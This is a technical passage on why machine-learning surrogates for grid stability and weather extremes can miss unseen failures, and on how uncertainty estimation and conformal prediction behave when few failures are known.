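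These records are local, which helps reconcile the results. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model's training data probably includes similar heat somewhere. But the first FourCastNet experiment removed strong tropical storms from the training data everywhere. A model could do well on local records and still fail on an event stronger than any of its kind in the training data.

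Newer models can still underestimate storm strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it underestimated their peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% on average. For another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, the developers added a dedicated cyclone database to the training data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, they report better intensity forecasts than specialized regional physics models produce. This encouraging result shows that better examples help, but it doesn't show that a model can do without them.

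Grid operators depend on these forecasts because weather affects both demand and equipment. A heat wave can push equipment to its limits and lightning can knock out a line, as the news outlet SAN notes in *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. When Wessel and colleagues looked only at record heat, the typical error of the ensemble average was 1.4–2.9°C for the AI models and 2.8–4.1°C for the physics ensemble. If each extra degree adds 1 GW of cooling demand, a forecast that is three degrees too low understates demand by 3 GW. Operators would then run the day-ahead security assessment on a much easier operating state than the one that occurs, so even a perfect stability model would be assessing the wrong state.

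Grid models can also fail directly on unseen strengths, as GridSFM did in the earlier example with demand 10% beyond the last solvable point.

### An unseen combination of known conditions

Combinations of conditions are much more likely to be missing from training data than single conditions. Suppose very high exports occur in 5% of hours, very low wind in 5%, and an outage of a certain line in 2%. If the three are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 20,000 on average. A record of 4,393 hourly states, the size of the Slovenian dataset, would have about an 80% chance of containing no such hour, although it would contain roughly 220 hours of high exports, 220 of low wind and 88 with the line out. A check that each input lies within its training range would not flag the combination.

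The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is a real example. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the northward wind and the humidity around the city were each near the top of their recorded ranges, but together they carried more moisture northward than any event in the regional training data. Rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm.

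Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than the old maximum.

A model could succeed here by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. Many similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred at other places in the Northern Hemisphere. Further tests, including partial retraining on altered data, supported translocation, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. A conclusive test would require retraining the models from scratch without the similar storms, which was too expensive.

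Translocation is probably harder on a grid. The atmosphere follows the same physics over Dubai as over Texas, but each part of a grid has its own lines, generators and protection settings. A weak corridor in the north may therefore reveal little about one in the south. Grid foundation models might benefit from similar failures on other grids in their training data. But Jolotia and Pareek found mixed results, so this shouldn't be assumed without a test in which developers withhold a kind of failure from the training data for every network.

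### An unknown mechanism

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel listed causes including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid generator disconnections. No machine-learning system was among them. The blackout is relevant here because it shows what a new failure mechanism looks like before it causes a failure.

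Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing net work. Power plants help control voltage by supplying or absorbing it. If plants that are absorbing reactive power disconnect, the voltage rises. Other plants may then disconnect to protect their equipment, which raises the voltage further.

According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel's earlier factual report described the day of the blackout as a typical spring day, with renewable output following its usual pattern. Voltage became more variable from about 09:00. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* reports that voltage fluctuations and oscillations then triggered widespread shutdowns of generation, particularly solar and wind plants, followed by a cascade of overvoltage shutdowns. According to the trade site Digital Substation,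 the first disconnections came at 12:32 and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Power Peak Digest, citing the factual report, reports that more than 2.5 GW of generation tripped suddenly and voltage on the 400 kV network passed 435 kV.

ENTSO-E (2026) calls the blackout "a first of its kind event". In the more familiar kind of voltage collapse, heavy demand pulls the voltage down until equipment can no longer operate. In Spain the voltage rose, and the plants' protection against high voltage spread the failure.

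A model trained on earlier European incidents would have had no example of such a cascade. It would probably also have lacked some necessary inputs. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that small solar installations can be sensitive to high voltage even while the transmission voltage is within its limits. A model that receives only transmission measurements has no data on the voltage at those installations. Modern Power Systems also shows plants whose actual reactive power differed from what operators had requested, so a model that took the requested values as inputs would have had incorrect data about the grid.

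The label could also have been wrong for the purpose. The stability index described earlier covers only the ten seconds after a fault, so a surrogate could predict it perfectly and still give no information about a voltage cascade that takes 90 seconds.

A measure of unfamiliarity might not have raised an alarm either. Generation and exports looked ordinary that morning. A model that tracked voltage variability might have flagged its growth as unusual, but a model that processed one snapshot of the grid at a time could have missed it.

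### Errors in the simulator

Engineers can try to fill these gaps by searching a simulator for failures, but a simulator can only produce failures whose mechanisms it represents. Grid simulators, for example, currently represent data centers poorly.

Many data centers switch to backup power when the voltage dips. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a fault on a 230 kV line that coincided with a loss of about 1,500 MW of data center demand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC has analysed many such losses since 2022, and planning studies did not predict them.

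Arowolo and colleagues simulate constant-impedance loads, which could produce a wrong label in this way. The power such a load draws varies with the square of the voltage, so if a fault cuts the voltage to 70% of normal, a 500 MW load falls to 245 MW and returns to 500 MW once the voltage recovers. A real data center might drop to zero and stay there, leaving 500 MW of surplus generation that the simulation doesn't include.

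SAN reports that NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data-center load, and that grid modelling tools could not predict the response of about 25,504 MW of it (77%) to a disturbance. In an alert issued at its highest warning level, NERC (2026) states that companies responsible for the grid generally lacked sufficient processes and methods to address the risks of such loads. The 77% is a share of data-center capacity, so it does not mean that 77% of simulated stability labels are wrong. The effect on labels would depend on how much of this load is near a given fault.

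A surrogate's uncertainty estimate leaves this kind of error out. Let y be the real outcome for an operating state, f the simulator's result and ŷ the surrogate's prediction. Then:

y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − ŷ)

The first bracket is the simulator's error, and the second is the surrogate's error in copying the simulator. The training data contain only states and values of f, so they provide information only about the second error.

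Suppose the simulator gives a critical clearing time of 130 milliseconds for a fault, but the true value is 95. Several surrogates trained on the simulator's results predict between 125 and 131 milliseconds. Protection equipment needs 100 milliseconds to clear the fault, so every surrogate predicts that the grid will remain stable, but it won't. Training them on ten times as many simulations might narrow the range to 129–131 milliseconds, but the predictions would still be wrong. Testing them on new simulated cases would not reveal the error, because those cases come from the same simulator.

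Standard reconstructions of the same weather can disagree about which extremes occurred. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them for 2022 and found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appear in both. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model could match ERA5 perfectly and still predict winds that are too weak.

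Engineers can estimate part of the simulator's error by varying its assumptions. For example, they could simulate the same fault three times, with a data center staying connected, losing half its load, or disconnecting completely. If the label changes, they know it depends on something they haven't measured. This method covers only the alternatives they think of. Engineers who had left small solar inverters out of the model would not have discovered the inverters' sensitivity this way.

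Measurements of real disturbances would help more. EEPower lists dynamic fault recording at data centers among the practices NERC wants the industry to adopt. Such recordings let engineers compare a simulation with what happened and estimate the first bracket directly. But they accumulate only as fast as faults occur, and engineers will have the fewest recordings of severe faults.

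## How can a model estimate what it does not know?

Many methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty compare several models that fit the same training data. If the models disagree about a new state, the data isn't enough to determine what would happen there.

### Many models that fit the same data

Bayesian statistics has a rule for weighing the models:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h)

Here h is a candidate model and D is the training data. The prior, p(h), is the model's plausibility before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of the data if the model is right. Their product, rescaled so that the values for all candidates add up to 1, is the posterior, p(h | D). A Bayesian prediction averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each by its candidate's posterior.

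The region that imports and exports power over one long line has training data for wind output from 0 to 2 GW, and above 5 GW a fault would make its grid unstable. Suppose there are two candidate models. Model A predicts that more wind always makes the grid more stable, while model B agrees up to 5 GW but predicts instability above that. Both fit the data equally well, so the data doesn't change their relative plausibility. If an engineer gives B a prior of 10%, its posterior is also 10%, and the Bayesian probability of instability at 6 GW is about 10%. The small ReLU network in the earlier example gave a probability of about 0.00002.

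The 10% comes entirely from the prior, though. If the engineer had not thought of model B, the Bayesian answer would have been as wrong as the network's. A neural network also has too many possible weight settings to list, so practical methods use a small sample of them or an approximation.

Once there are several predictions for a state, we can split their uncertainty into two parts. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability p leaves us about the outcome:

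H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 (the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The most common split, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested on a wide range of methods, is:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

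The average entropy is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, because it would remain even if we knew which model was right. The mutual information is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right.

| Instability probabilities from five models | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
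|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.308 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.308 from all five | 0.308 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.01 from all five | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

An operator who saw only the average could not tell the first two rows apart. The mutual information shows that the models in the first row disagree, which is a good reason to run a simulation. But it measures only how much the models disagree with each other, so it is also zero in the last row, even if the state is unstable and all five models are wrong.

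### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model for which we can do the Bayesian calculation exactly, provided the output is a continuous quantity such as the critical clearing time. The engineer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs of two states a and b should be. A common choice is:

k(a, b) = s² × exp( −(a − b)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here s is the typical size of the variation in the output, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the output stays similar. For a new state, the process predicts a normal distribution with:

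mean = m + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = s² − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

In these formulas, m is the output expected before any data, y is the list of training outputs, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training states, and k contains those between the new state and each training state. If some training states are similar to the new one, the mean moves from m toward their outputs and the variance falls from s².

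The training outputs y don't appear in the formula for the variance. If two of 500 training states are unstable, then for a given kernel the variance around them is the same as if they had been stable. The variance therefore depends on where engineers have run simulations, not on how surprising the results were.

It also depends heavily on the length scale. Suppose the engineer expects a critical clearing time of 150 milliseconds, give or take 40, before seeing any data. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only training state has 2 GW of wind and a clearing time of 200 milliseconds. The true value at 6 GW is 90, and the protection equipment needs 100. The predictions for 6 GW are:

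| Length scale | Predicted clearing time | Standard deviation | Probability that it is below 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 150 ms | 40 ms | 11% |
| 4 GW | 180 ms | 32 ms | 0.6% |
| 10 GW | 196 ms | 15 ms | less than one in a billion |

Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a short length scale returns to the engineer's original expectation, as it should. With a long length scale, it instead predicts that the grid is almost certainly safe.

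Software usually chooses the length scale that makes the training outputs most probable. If 498 training states are stable and two are unstable, the stable ones largely determine the choice. If the clearing time changes slowly among the stable states and then collapses over a short distance, the software would pick a long length scale and also apply it near the collapse, where it is most misleading. An engineer can set a shorter length scale by hand to prevent this, but that widens the range of uncertainty everywhere.

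Gaussian processes are also slow on large datasets. The computation needed for an exact result grows with the cube of the number of training states, so 120,000 states require a million times as much as 1,200. If the labels are just "stable" and "unstable", the exact formulas don't apply and the engineer needs an approximation. Engineers also use the variance to choose which states to simulate next.

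### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, often about five, that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement among them is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, but the method needs no new mathematics and works with any network.

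The random starting weights account for only part of the uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices during training, from data uncertainty, which comes from having one particular training set rather than another. They argue that many methods capture only the procedural part. If a training set contains three failures, every network in a deep ensemble learns from the same three and sees no others.

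The wind example shows how networks can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five networks learn slightly different versions of the same trend, each scoring "stable" as −1 + a × (wind output in GW), with a between 1.6 and 2.4. At 2 GW, their probabilities of "stable" run from 0.90 to 0.98. At 6 GW, their scores spread three times as widely, from 8.6 to 13.4, but every probability is above 0.9998. The mutual information at 6 GW is therefore close to zero even though all five networks are wrong, and it is lower than at 2 GW, where they are all right.

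Training each network on a random resample of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, adds some data uncertainty. With two failures among 500 states, about 13% of the resamples contain neither, so the networks will disagree more near those two states. But no resample can contain a kind of failure missing from the original data.

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. It runs the same state through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the answers as if they came from 50 models. This takes less computation than training 50 networks, but each prediction takes 50 runs.

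All 50 versions are thinned copies of one network, and the spread of their outputs depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Suppose a score of −6.9 is the sum of 100 equal contributions. Each run drops each contribution with a 10% probability and scales up the rest to compensate. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.23, so nearly every run gives a probability between 0.0006 and 0.0016. This narrow range would make the network look confident to an operator, whether it had learned those contributions from two failures or from 2,000.

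The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The more slowly the loss rises, the more the weights can change and still fit the data almost equally well. The method turns this curvature into a normal distribution around the best weights and averages the predictions over it. Developers often apply it only to the network's last layer, because the full calculation needs a number for every pair of weights. The method takes little compute and can be added after training, but it covers only models close to the one that training happened to produce.

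With few failures, the uncertainty estimate depends strongly on the prior. In logistic regression, a training state with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p) to the curvature for the intercept. A state near the boundary, with p = 0.5, adds 0.25, while 498 stable states at 0.001 and two failures at 0.99 together add only 0.52. Ignoring the other coefficients, the standard deviation of the intercept is then 1/√0.52, or about 1.4. If the engineer chooses a prior that adds 10 to the curvature, about 19 times as much as the data, the standard deviation drops to 0.3.

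Even the wider distribution would not reveal the missed failures in the invented example, because King and Zeng's correction would raise a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.002.

### Distance-aware networks

Some methods measure directly how unfamiliar a state is. They take the features that a network computes in its later layers and compare them with the features of the training states. Mucsányi and colleagues tested several methods of this type:

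- The Mahalanobis method fits a bell-shaped cloud to the training features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the clouds.
- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a central point for each class and measures closeness with radial basis functions, the fading bumps described earlier.
- SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.
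- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) combines fitted clouds with the spectral normalization used in SNGP.

Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In suitable networks, it also helps keep distant inputs from ending up with the same features. Training a network to separate two classes does not require it to preserve other differences between inputs. If a high flow on one line is enough to identify the only three failures in the data, the network can ignore everything else about a state. An unfamiliar state with an ordinary flow on that line would then have features similar to those of familiar states.

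Most of these methods are fast because they need only one run of the network per prediction, but their scores have no natural scale. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) notes that distance and density methods can rank states sensibly from familiar to unfamiliar, but that the size of the score is hard to justify. A distance also can't show whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous. An unusually quiet holiday may be as far from the training data as an approaching voltage collapse.

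Two or three failures are also far too few to fit a cloud. With 64 features, a cloud's shape depends on 2,080 variances and covariances, and three points always lie in a plane. A developer can use the same shape for both classes, but then the stable states determine it. In practice, such a method mostly measures distance from the stable states. This is still useful for flagging failures that look unlike normal operation, but it would miss failures that look normal.

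Results on photographs vary a lot between methods. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed normal photographs with digitally corrupted ones and tested whether each method gave the corrupted ones higher uncertainty. DDU did worst, giving the corrupted photograph higher uncertainty than the normal one in only 67.5% of pairs. The Mahalanobis method did best, probably because its developers' procedure tunes it on examples of the shift it should detect, which here were corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made the corruptions one level more severe. Grid engineers would have difficulty using this method because they would need examples of the unfamiliar states they want it to detect.

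### Evidential networks

An evidential network predicts its own uncertainty in a single run. For two classes, it outputs an amount of evidence for "unstable" and an amount for "stable", both zero or more. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the evidence as pseudo-counts, as if the network had observed that many similar cases. In the standard version:

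probability of instability = (unstable evidence + 1) / (total evidence + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (total evidence + 2)

With no evidence, the probability of "unstable" is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 18 units of evidence for "stable" and none for "unstable", the probability of "unstable" falls to 0.05 and the uncertainty to 0.1.

These formulas fit rare failures badly. A failure probability of 0.001 requires at least 998 units of evidence, so the uncertainty can't exceed 0.002. The network therefore can't represent a state that is probably safe but has little data behind it. Liu and colleagues mention a variant that replaces the starting probability of 0.5 with the class's share of the training data. If failures make up 0.5% of that data, a state without evidence gets a failure probability of 0.005 and an uncertainty of 1.

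A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the correct amount of evidence. The training data shows whether a state was unstable, but not how uncertain the network should have been. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows what happens when a network has to learn its uncertainty without that information.

A network can be trained to minimise the squared error between its predicted probability and the outcome (1 for unstable, 0 for stable). If the true rate of instability is 5%, a network that always predicts 0.05 has an average loss of 0.0475. A network that splits its belief equally between the two values 0.01 and 0.09 has a higher average loss, 0.0491, because any spread adds its own variance to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the spread is zero, even if the network has seen only ten records.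 Bengs and colleagues prove that such losses always favour complete certainty about the probability.

Developers therefore add a regularizer, a term that rewards spread, with a weight λ that they choose. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the best solution is still complete certainty, and if it is too large, the uncertainty doesn't disappear even with unlimited data. The regularizer applies again to every training record, so its influence doesn't fade as data accumulates, unlike that of the prior in ordinary Bayesian learning.

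They also measured the effect in a simulation with a 5% class. The table shows how uncertain the best solution was about the true rate, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 9.97 (completely ignorant):

| Weight λ | 10 records | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

With ten records, the developer's choice of λ moves the answer from certainty to almost complete ignorance. The values were nearly the same when the two classes were equally common. So with two or three failures in the data, the reported uncertainty mostly reflects the developer's choice of λ.

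In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. Ideally, an evidential network trained on one of those sets should estimate the same spread. Without a regularizer, one common type of evidential network estimated almost none. With a regularizer, its estimate was wider but still differed substantially from the measured spread, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. Varying the regularizer's strength, λ, from 0 to 0.5 didn't fix this.

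Jürgens and colleagues show that the regularizer sets an "uncertainty budget" for the total uncertainty across all training records. In a training set with 498 stable states and two unstable ones, the stable states account for nearly all of that total, so a budget that suits them may be quite wrong for the unstable ones. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential uncertainty is meaningful only as a relative measure. An engineer could use it to decide which of two states to simulate first, but should not treat an uncertainty of 0.1 as an absolute amount.

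*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that evidential methods behave more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and can do well in practice despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Adding uncertainty about the network's weights helps, but takes more computation.

Defenders of the method have since narrowed their claims. Liu and colleagues point out that an evidential network uses a single fixed set of weights, so it can't represent uncertainty about which model is right. On their interpretation, it measures "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities once the weights are fixed. They accept that this uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data and that results are very sensitive to design choices. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies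 evidential learning to click data, also accepts the theoretical criticism but defends the method as a useful heuristic. Its model relies on a regularizer and early stopping to prevent a collapse into certainty.

Other designs still have weights that someone must choose. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), an evidential surrogate for scientific simulations, has two such weights in its loss and adjusts its uncertainty in a separate conformal step. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces probability with possibility theory, which rates how possible each hypothesis is without requiring the ratings to add up to 1. It reports competitive results, but its loss also has a regularizer with an adjustable weight.

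### Do the two estimates measure different things?

The entropy split is useful only if each part responds to its own kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using twelve methods that produce a range of predictions. With every method, photographs with high aleatoric estimates also tended to have high epistemic estimates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means both estimates rank the photographs identically.

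Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also scarcer in the training data. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got much better separation by using two unrelated methods, the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network, which had a correlation of only 0.15.

Jiménez and colleagues explain one reason the split can fail even when the two numbers differ. A model can be wrong in the same way every time a developer trains it, for example because regularization makes it too smooth. Comparing such models can't reveal the shared error, which statisticians call bias. In their example, a deep ensemble fitted to almost noiseless data from a rapidly changing function smoothed over the changes. Its estimate of the noise in the data included its own errors, and its epistemic estimate was low in the region where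 it was wrong.

This is a serious problem for surrogates of a grid simulator. When the inputs fully describe the fault, all uncertainty about the label is epistemic. But if five models all give a state a 0.308 probability of instability, the formula counts the whole 0.62 nats as aleatoric. An operator who relied on that classification would conclude that more knowledge couldn't help, even though one simulation would show whether the state is stable.

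An operator with such a surrogate may therefore not need to split the uncertainty. If there is time to run a simulation, any uncertainty about the label justifies one, so the total entropy would be enough. For this to work, the missed failures must have higher total uncertainty than the stable states around them. The results on photographs suggest that elaborate methods may not help much with this. When Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones, most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidential methods scored considerably higher, but they were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the models were allowed to abstain on uncertain cases.

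Hoarau responds to Jiménez and colleagues that we can still check whether an epistemic estimate is trustworthy for a given group of predictions, using a criterion he calls epistemic calibration. The criterion considers all the states for which a set of models gives the same pattern of predictions, and the share of those states that are unstable. The variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from that share. In the first row of the table of five models, the variance is 0.14. The estimate meets the criterion if 30.8% of such states are unstable, because the average squared distance is then also 0.14, but not if 80% are unstable, because the distance is then 0.38.

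Hoarau compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with each model identifying one class at a time. Monte Carlo dropout and a close variant did well, and random forests (collections of decision trees) did worst among the methods designed to give a spread of predictions. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data with a straight boundary between the classes, but it did poorly on the photographs, where a straight boundary doesn't fit. The quality of a method's uncertainty estimates therefore depended on how well its assumptions about the boundary matched the data.

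The rare class in those tests made up 10% of the photographs, which is much more common than many grid failures. With rarer failures, the criterion can fail to detect the problem. In the invented example, 200 of the 99,700 unflagged states are unstable. Suppose five models all gave each of those 99,700 states a 0.001 probability of being unstable. The variance would be zero, and the squared distance between 0.001 and the true share of 0.002 would be one millionth. The models would meet the criterion almost perfectly even though they missed 40% of the failures.

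*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that the problem comes from averaging, because a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. It recommends alternatives such as credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions left unaveraged. For the five disagreeing models, a credal set could give a probability of instability between 0.01 and 0.90, which is more informative to an operator than the single value 0.308. But the range depends on which models are in the set, and if all five give 0.01, it shrinks to a single point.

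### Results on grid data

Few studies of grid models report an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and some that report "uncertainty" measure something else. *Probabilistic and Explainable Machine Learning for Tabular Power Grid Data* (Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly data from 2020 to 2023 for the Continental European and Nordic grids. It predicts four measures of how far and how fast grid frequency strayed within each hour from 50 Hz, the value it stays close to when supply matches demand. Its two probabilistic models, TabNetProba and NGBoost, give a mean and a variance for each hour.

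The variance describes how widely the outcomes scatter around the mean, but the model does not separately estimate how uncertain either number is. If the mean is systematically wrong for some unusual kind of hour, the model can account for the error by predicting a larger variance, as in the example from Jiménez and colleagues. If the data contain no such hours, nothing in training pushes the model to predict a large variance for them.

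The same study found that ordinary versions of its models, without a variance, did worse on the largest frequency deviation in each hour. This is discouraging because large deviations can force operators to disconnect customers. The researchers suggest that the inputs lack key quantities, such as the inertia of the rotating generators. They also split the hours at random into training and test sets, so most test hours would have close neighbours in the training data. This makes the test easier than predicting an unfamiliar period.

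Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States is building surrogate models that estimate uncertainty for transient stability. Its SLOPE-Grid project runs simulations in advance and trains probabilistic models on the results, so that operators could use them during an emergency such as a wildfire. The project's leader says simulating 60 seconds of grid behaviour can take hours or days. The plan includes error estimates in advance and in real time, but the laboratory's description gives no figures for their accuracy.

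TabPFN, the general-purpose model that Arowolo and colleagues applied to security assessment, seems well suited to the problem because it can take a small table of labelled examples and approximate the Bayesian prediction for new rows. Its developers trained it on 100 million artificial datasets, which in effect are its prior. But a Bayesian prediction is already an average over possible explanations, and we can't tell from a single average of 0.308 whether those explanations agree. The entropy split therefore can't be calculated from this output alone.

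Arowolo and colleagues report four measures based on the model's yes-or-no answers and leave uncertainty quantification to future work. They made sure every training set contained at least one unstable state, so the results don't show how the model behaves when trained on no failures. They advise operators to validate the model's output before acting on it.

The missing test would be easy to run because the researchers already have the true labels and would need no new simulations. For the fault that left 1% of states unstable, a test set of 12,000 states contains about 120 unstable ones, and TabPFN missed about 49 of them. The test would compare the model's probabilities of instability for those 49 with its probabilities for the stable states. If most of the 49 had a probability of 0.2 or 0.3, a lower threshold or a rule that sends doubtful cases to a simulation would catch them, but neither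 would help if most had 0.001.

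## What can conformal prediction guarantee when few failures are known?

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a model's alarm threshold from labelled examples, and it guarantees a limit on how often the result is wrong. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated. But it needs a minimum number of known failures and only applies to future failures of the same kind.

### How split conformal prediction works

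The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled states into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set only.
2. Give each calibration state a score that is higher when the model fits the true outcome worse. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the engineer will tolerate. Call this score q.
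4. For a new state, compute the score that each possible outcome would have. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most q.

A security assessment has two outcomes, so the prediction set can contain "stable", "unstable", both or neither. If it contains both, the method can't rule out either, and the operator should run a simulation.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration states and the new state is equally likely. This is true if engineers draw them all at random from the same population. The new state's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, so it exceeds q with a probability of at most α. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger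 sets.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, because it is an average over all the states that the grid might meet.

### Covering 95% of states can miss every failure

In the invented example, 0.5% of states are unstable. The model gives 0.99 to the 300 failures it detects and 0.001 to everything else, including the 200 failures it misses. Suppose engineers calibrate it on 1,000 random states with α = 5%. About 995 of these are stable and have a score of 0.001, so the score at position 951 is also 0.001.

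Every stable state then gets the correct set, "stable". The 200 missed failures get the same set, which is wrong. For the 300 detected failures, "unstable" has a score of 0.01 and "stable" has a score of 0.99. Both exceed 0.001, so the set is empty. The sets therefore contain the true outcome for 99.5% of all states and for none of the failures. An operator could treat an empty set as an alarm, but nothing guarantees that failures will produce one.

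*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening (2026)* reports a similar problem in drug discovery, where programs search large collections of molecules for the few that might work as drugs. Ordinary conformal prediction covered the minority class less often than the target rate, and calibrating each class separately fixed this.

One could instead require much higher coverage of all states. Failures make up 0.5% of states, so if the sets are wrong for at most 0.025% of all states, they can be wrong for at most 5% of failures. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prove the general version of this rule and call it unsatisfactory because it makes prediction sets extremely wide. In the invented example, it requires at least 3,999 calibration states, which would include about eight failures that the model misses. The scores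 of those failures raise q to 0.999, so the set for every state on the grid contains both outcomes.

### Calibrating on failures alone

A more direct approach, class-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction, computes one threshold from the calibration failures and another from the stable calibration states. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support (2026)* describes the two-class version, in which the guarantee holds for each class separately. If the allowed error rate α is 5% for failures, the prediction set omits "unstable" for at most 5% of failures on average.

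Engineers can discard most of the stable states without affecting the threshold for failures, but the guarantee depends on how many failures are in the calibration data. If there are ten, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of getting a lower probability of instability than all of them, so no threshold based on those ten can guarantee a miss rate of 5%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most *a* requires at least 1/*a* − 1 calibration failures. When there are fewer, the usual rule, described in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training (2026)*, is to make the threshold infinite. Every set then includes "unstable", so the method never rules out failure and the operator has to simulate everything.

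With exactly 19 failures and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest probability the model gave any of them. Suppose a better model than the invented one has a threshold of 0.02 and gives 97% of stable states a lower probability. An operator can then rule out failure for about 96,500 of the 99,500 stable states. Simulating the remaining 3,500 or so states takes about 12 minutes at 0.2 seconds each, compared with five and a half hours for all 100,000. On average, the operator would miss at most 25 of the 500 failures.

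The invented model gets no such benefit. It scores 40% of failures at 0.001, so 19 calibration failures will almost certainly include at least one of them. The threshold then drops to 0.001 and every prediction set includes "unstable", so the guarantee holds but is useless.

The failures used for calibration must also be ones that the model didn't train on. Arowolo and colleagues' training set for their rarest kind of instability would contain about a dozen failures. Even if engineers kept all 12 for calibration, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee would be 1/13, or 7.7%.

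Pooling failures from all 22 faults would provide more data, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across faults. If one fault contributes 2% of the pooled failures, the model could miss every failure from that fault and still meet a 5% limit on missed failures.

### The guarantee can fail for one calibration set

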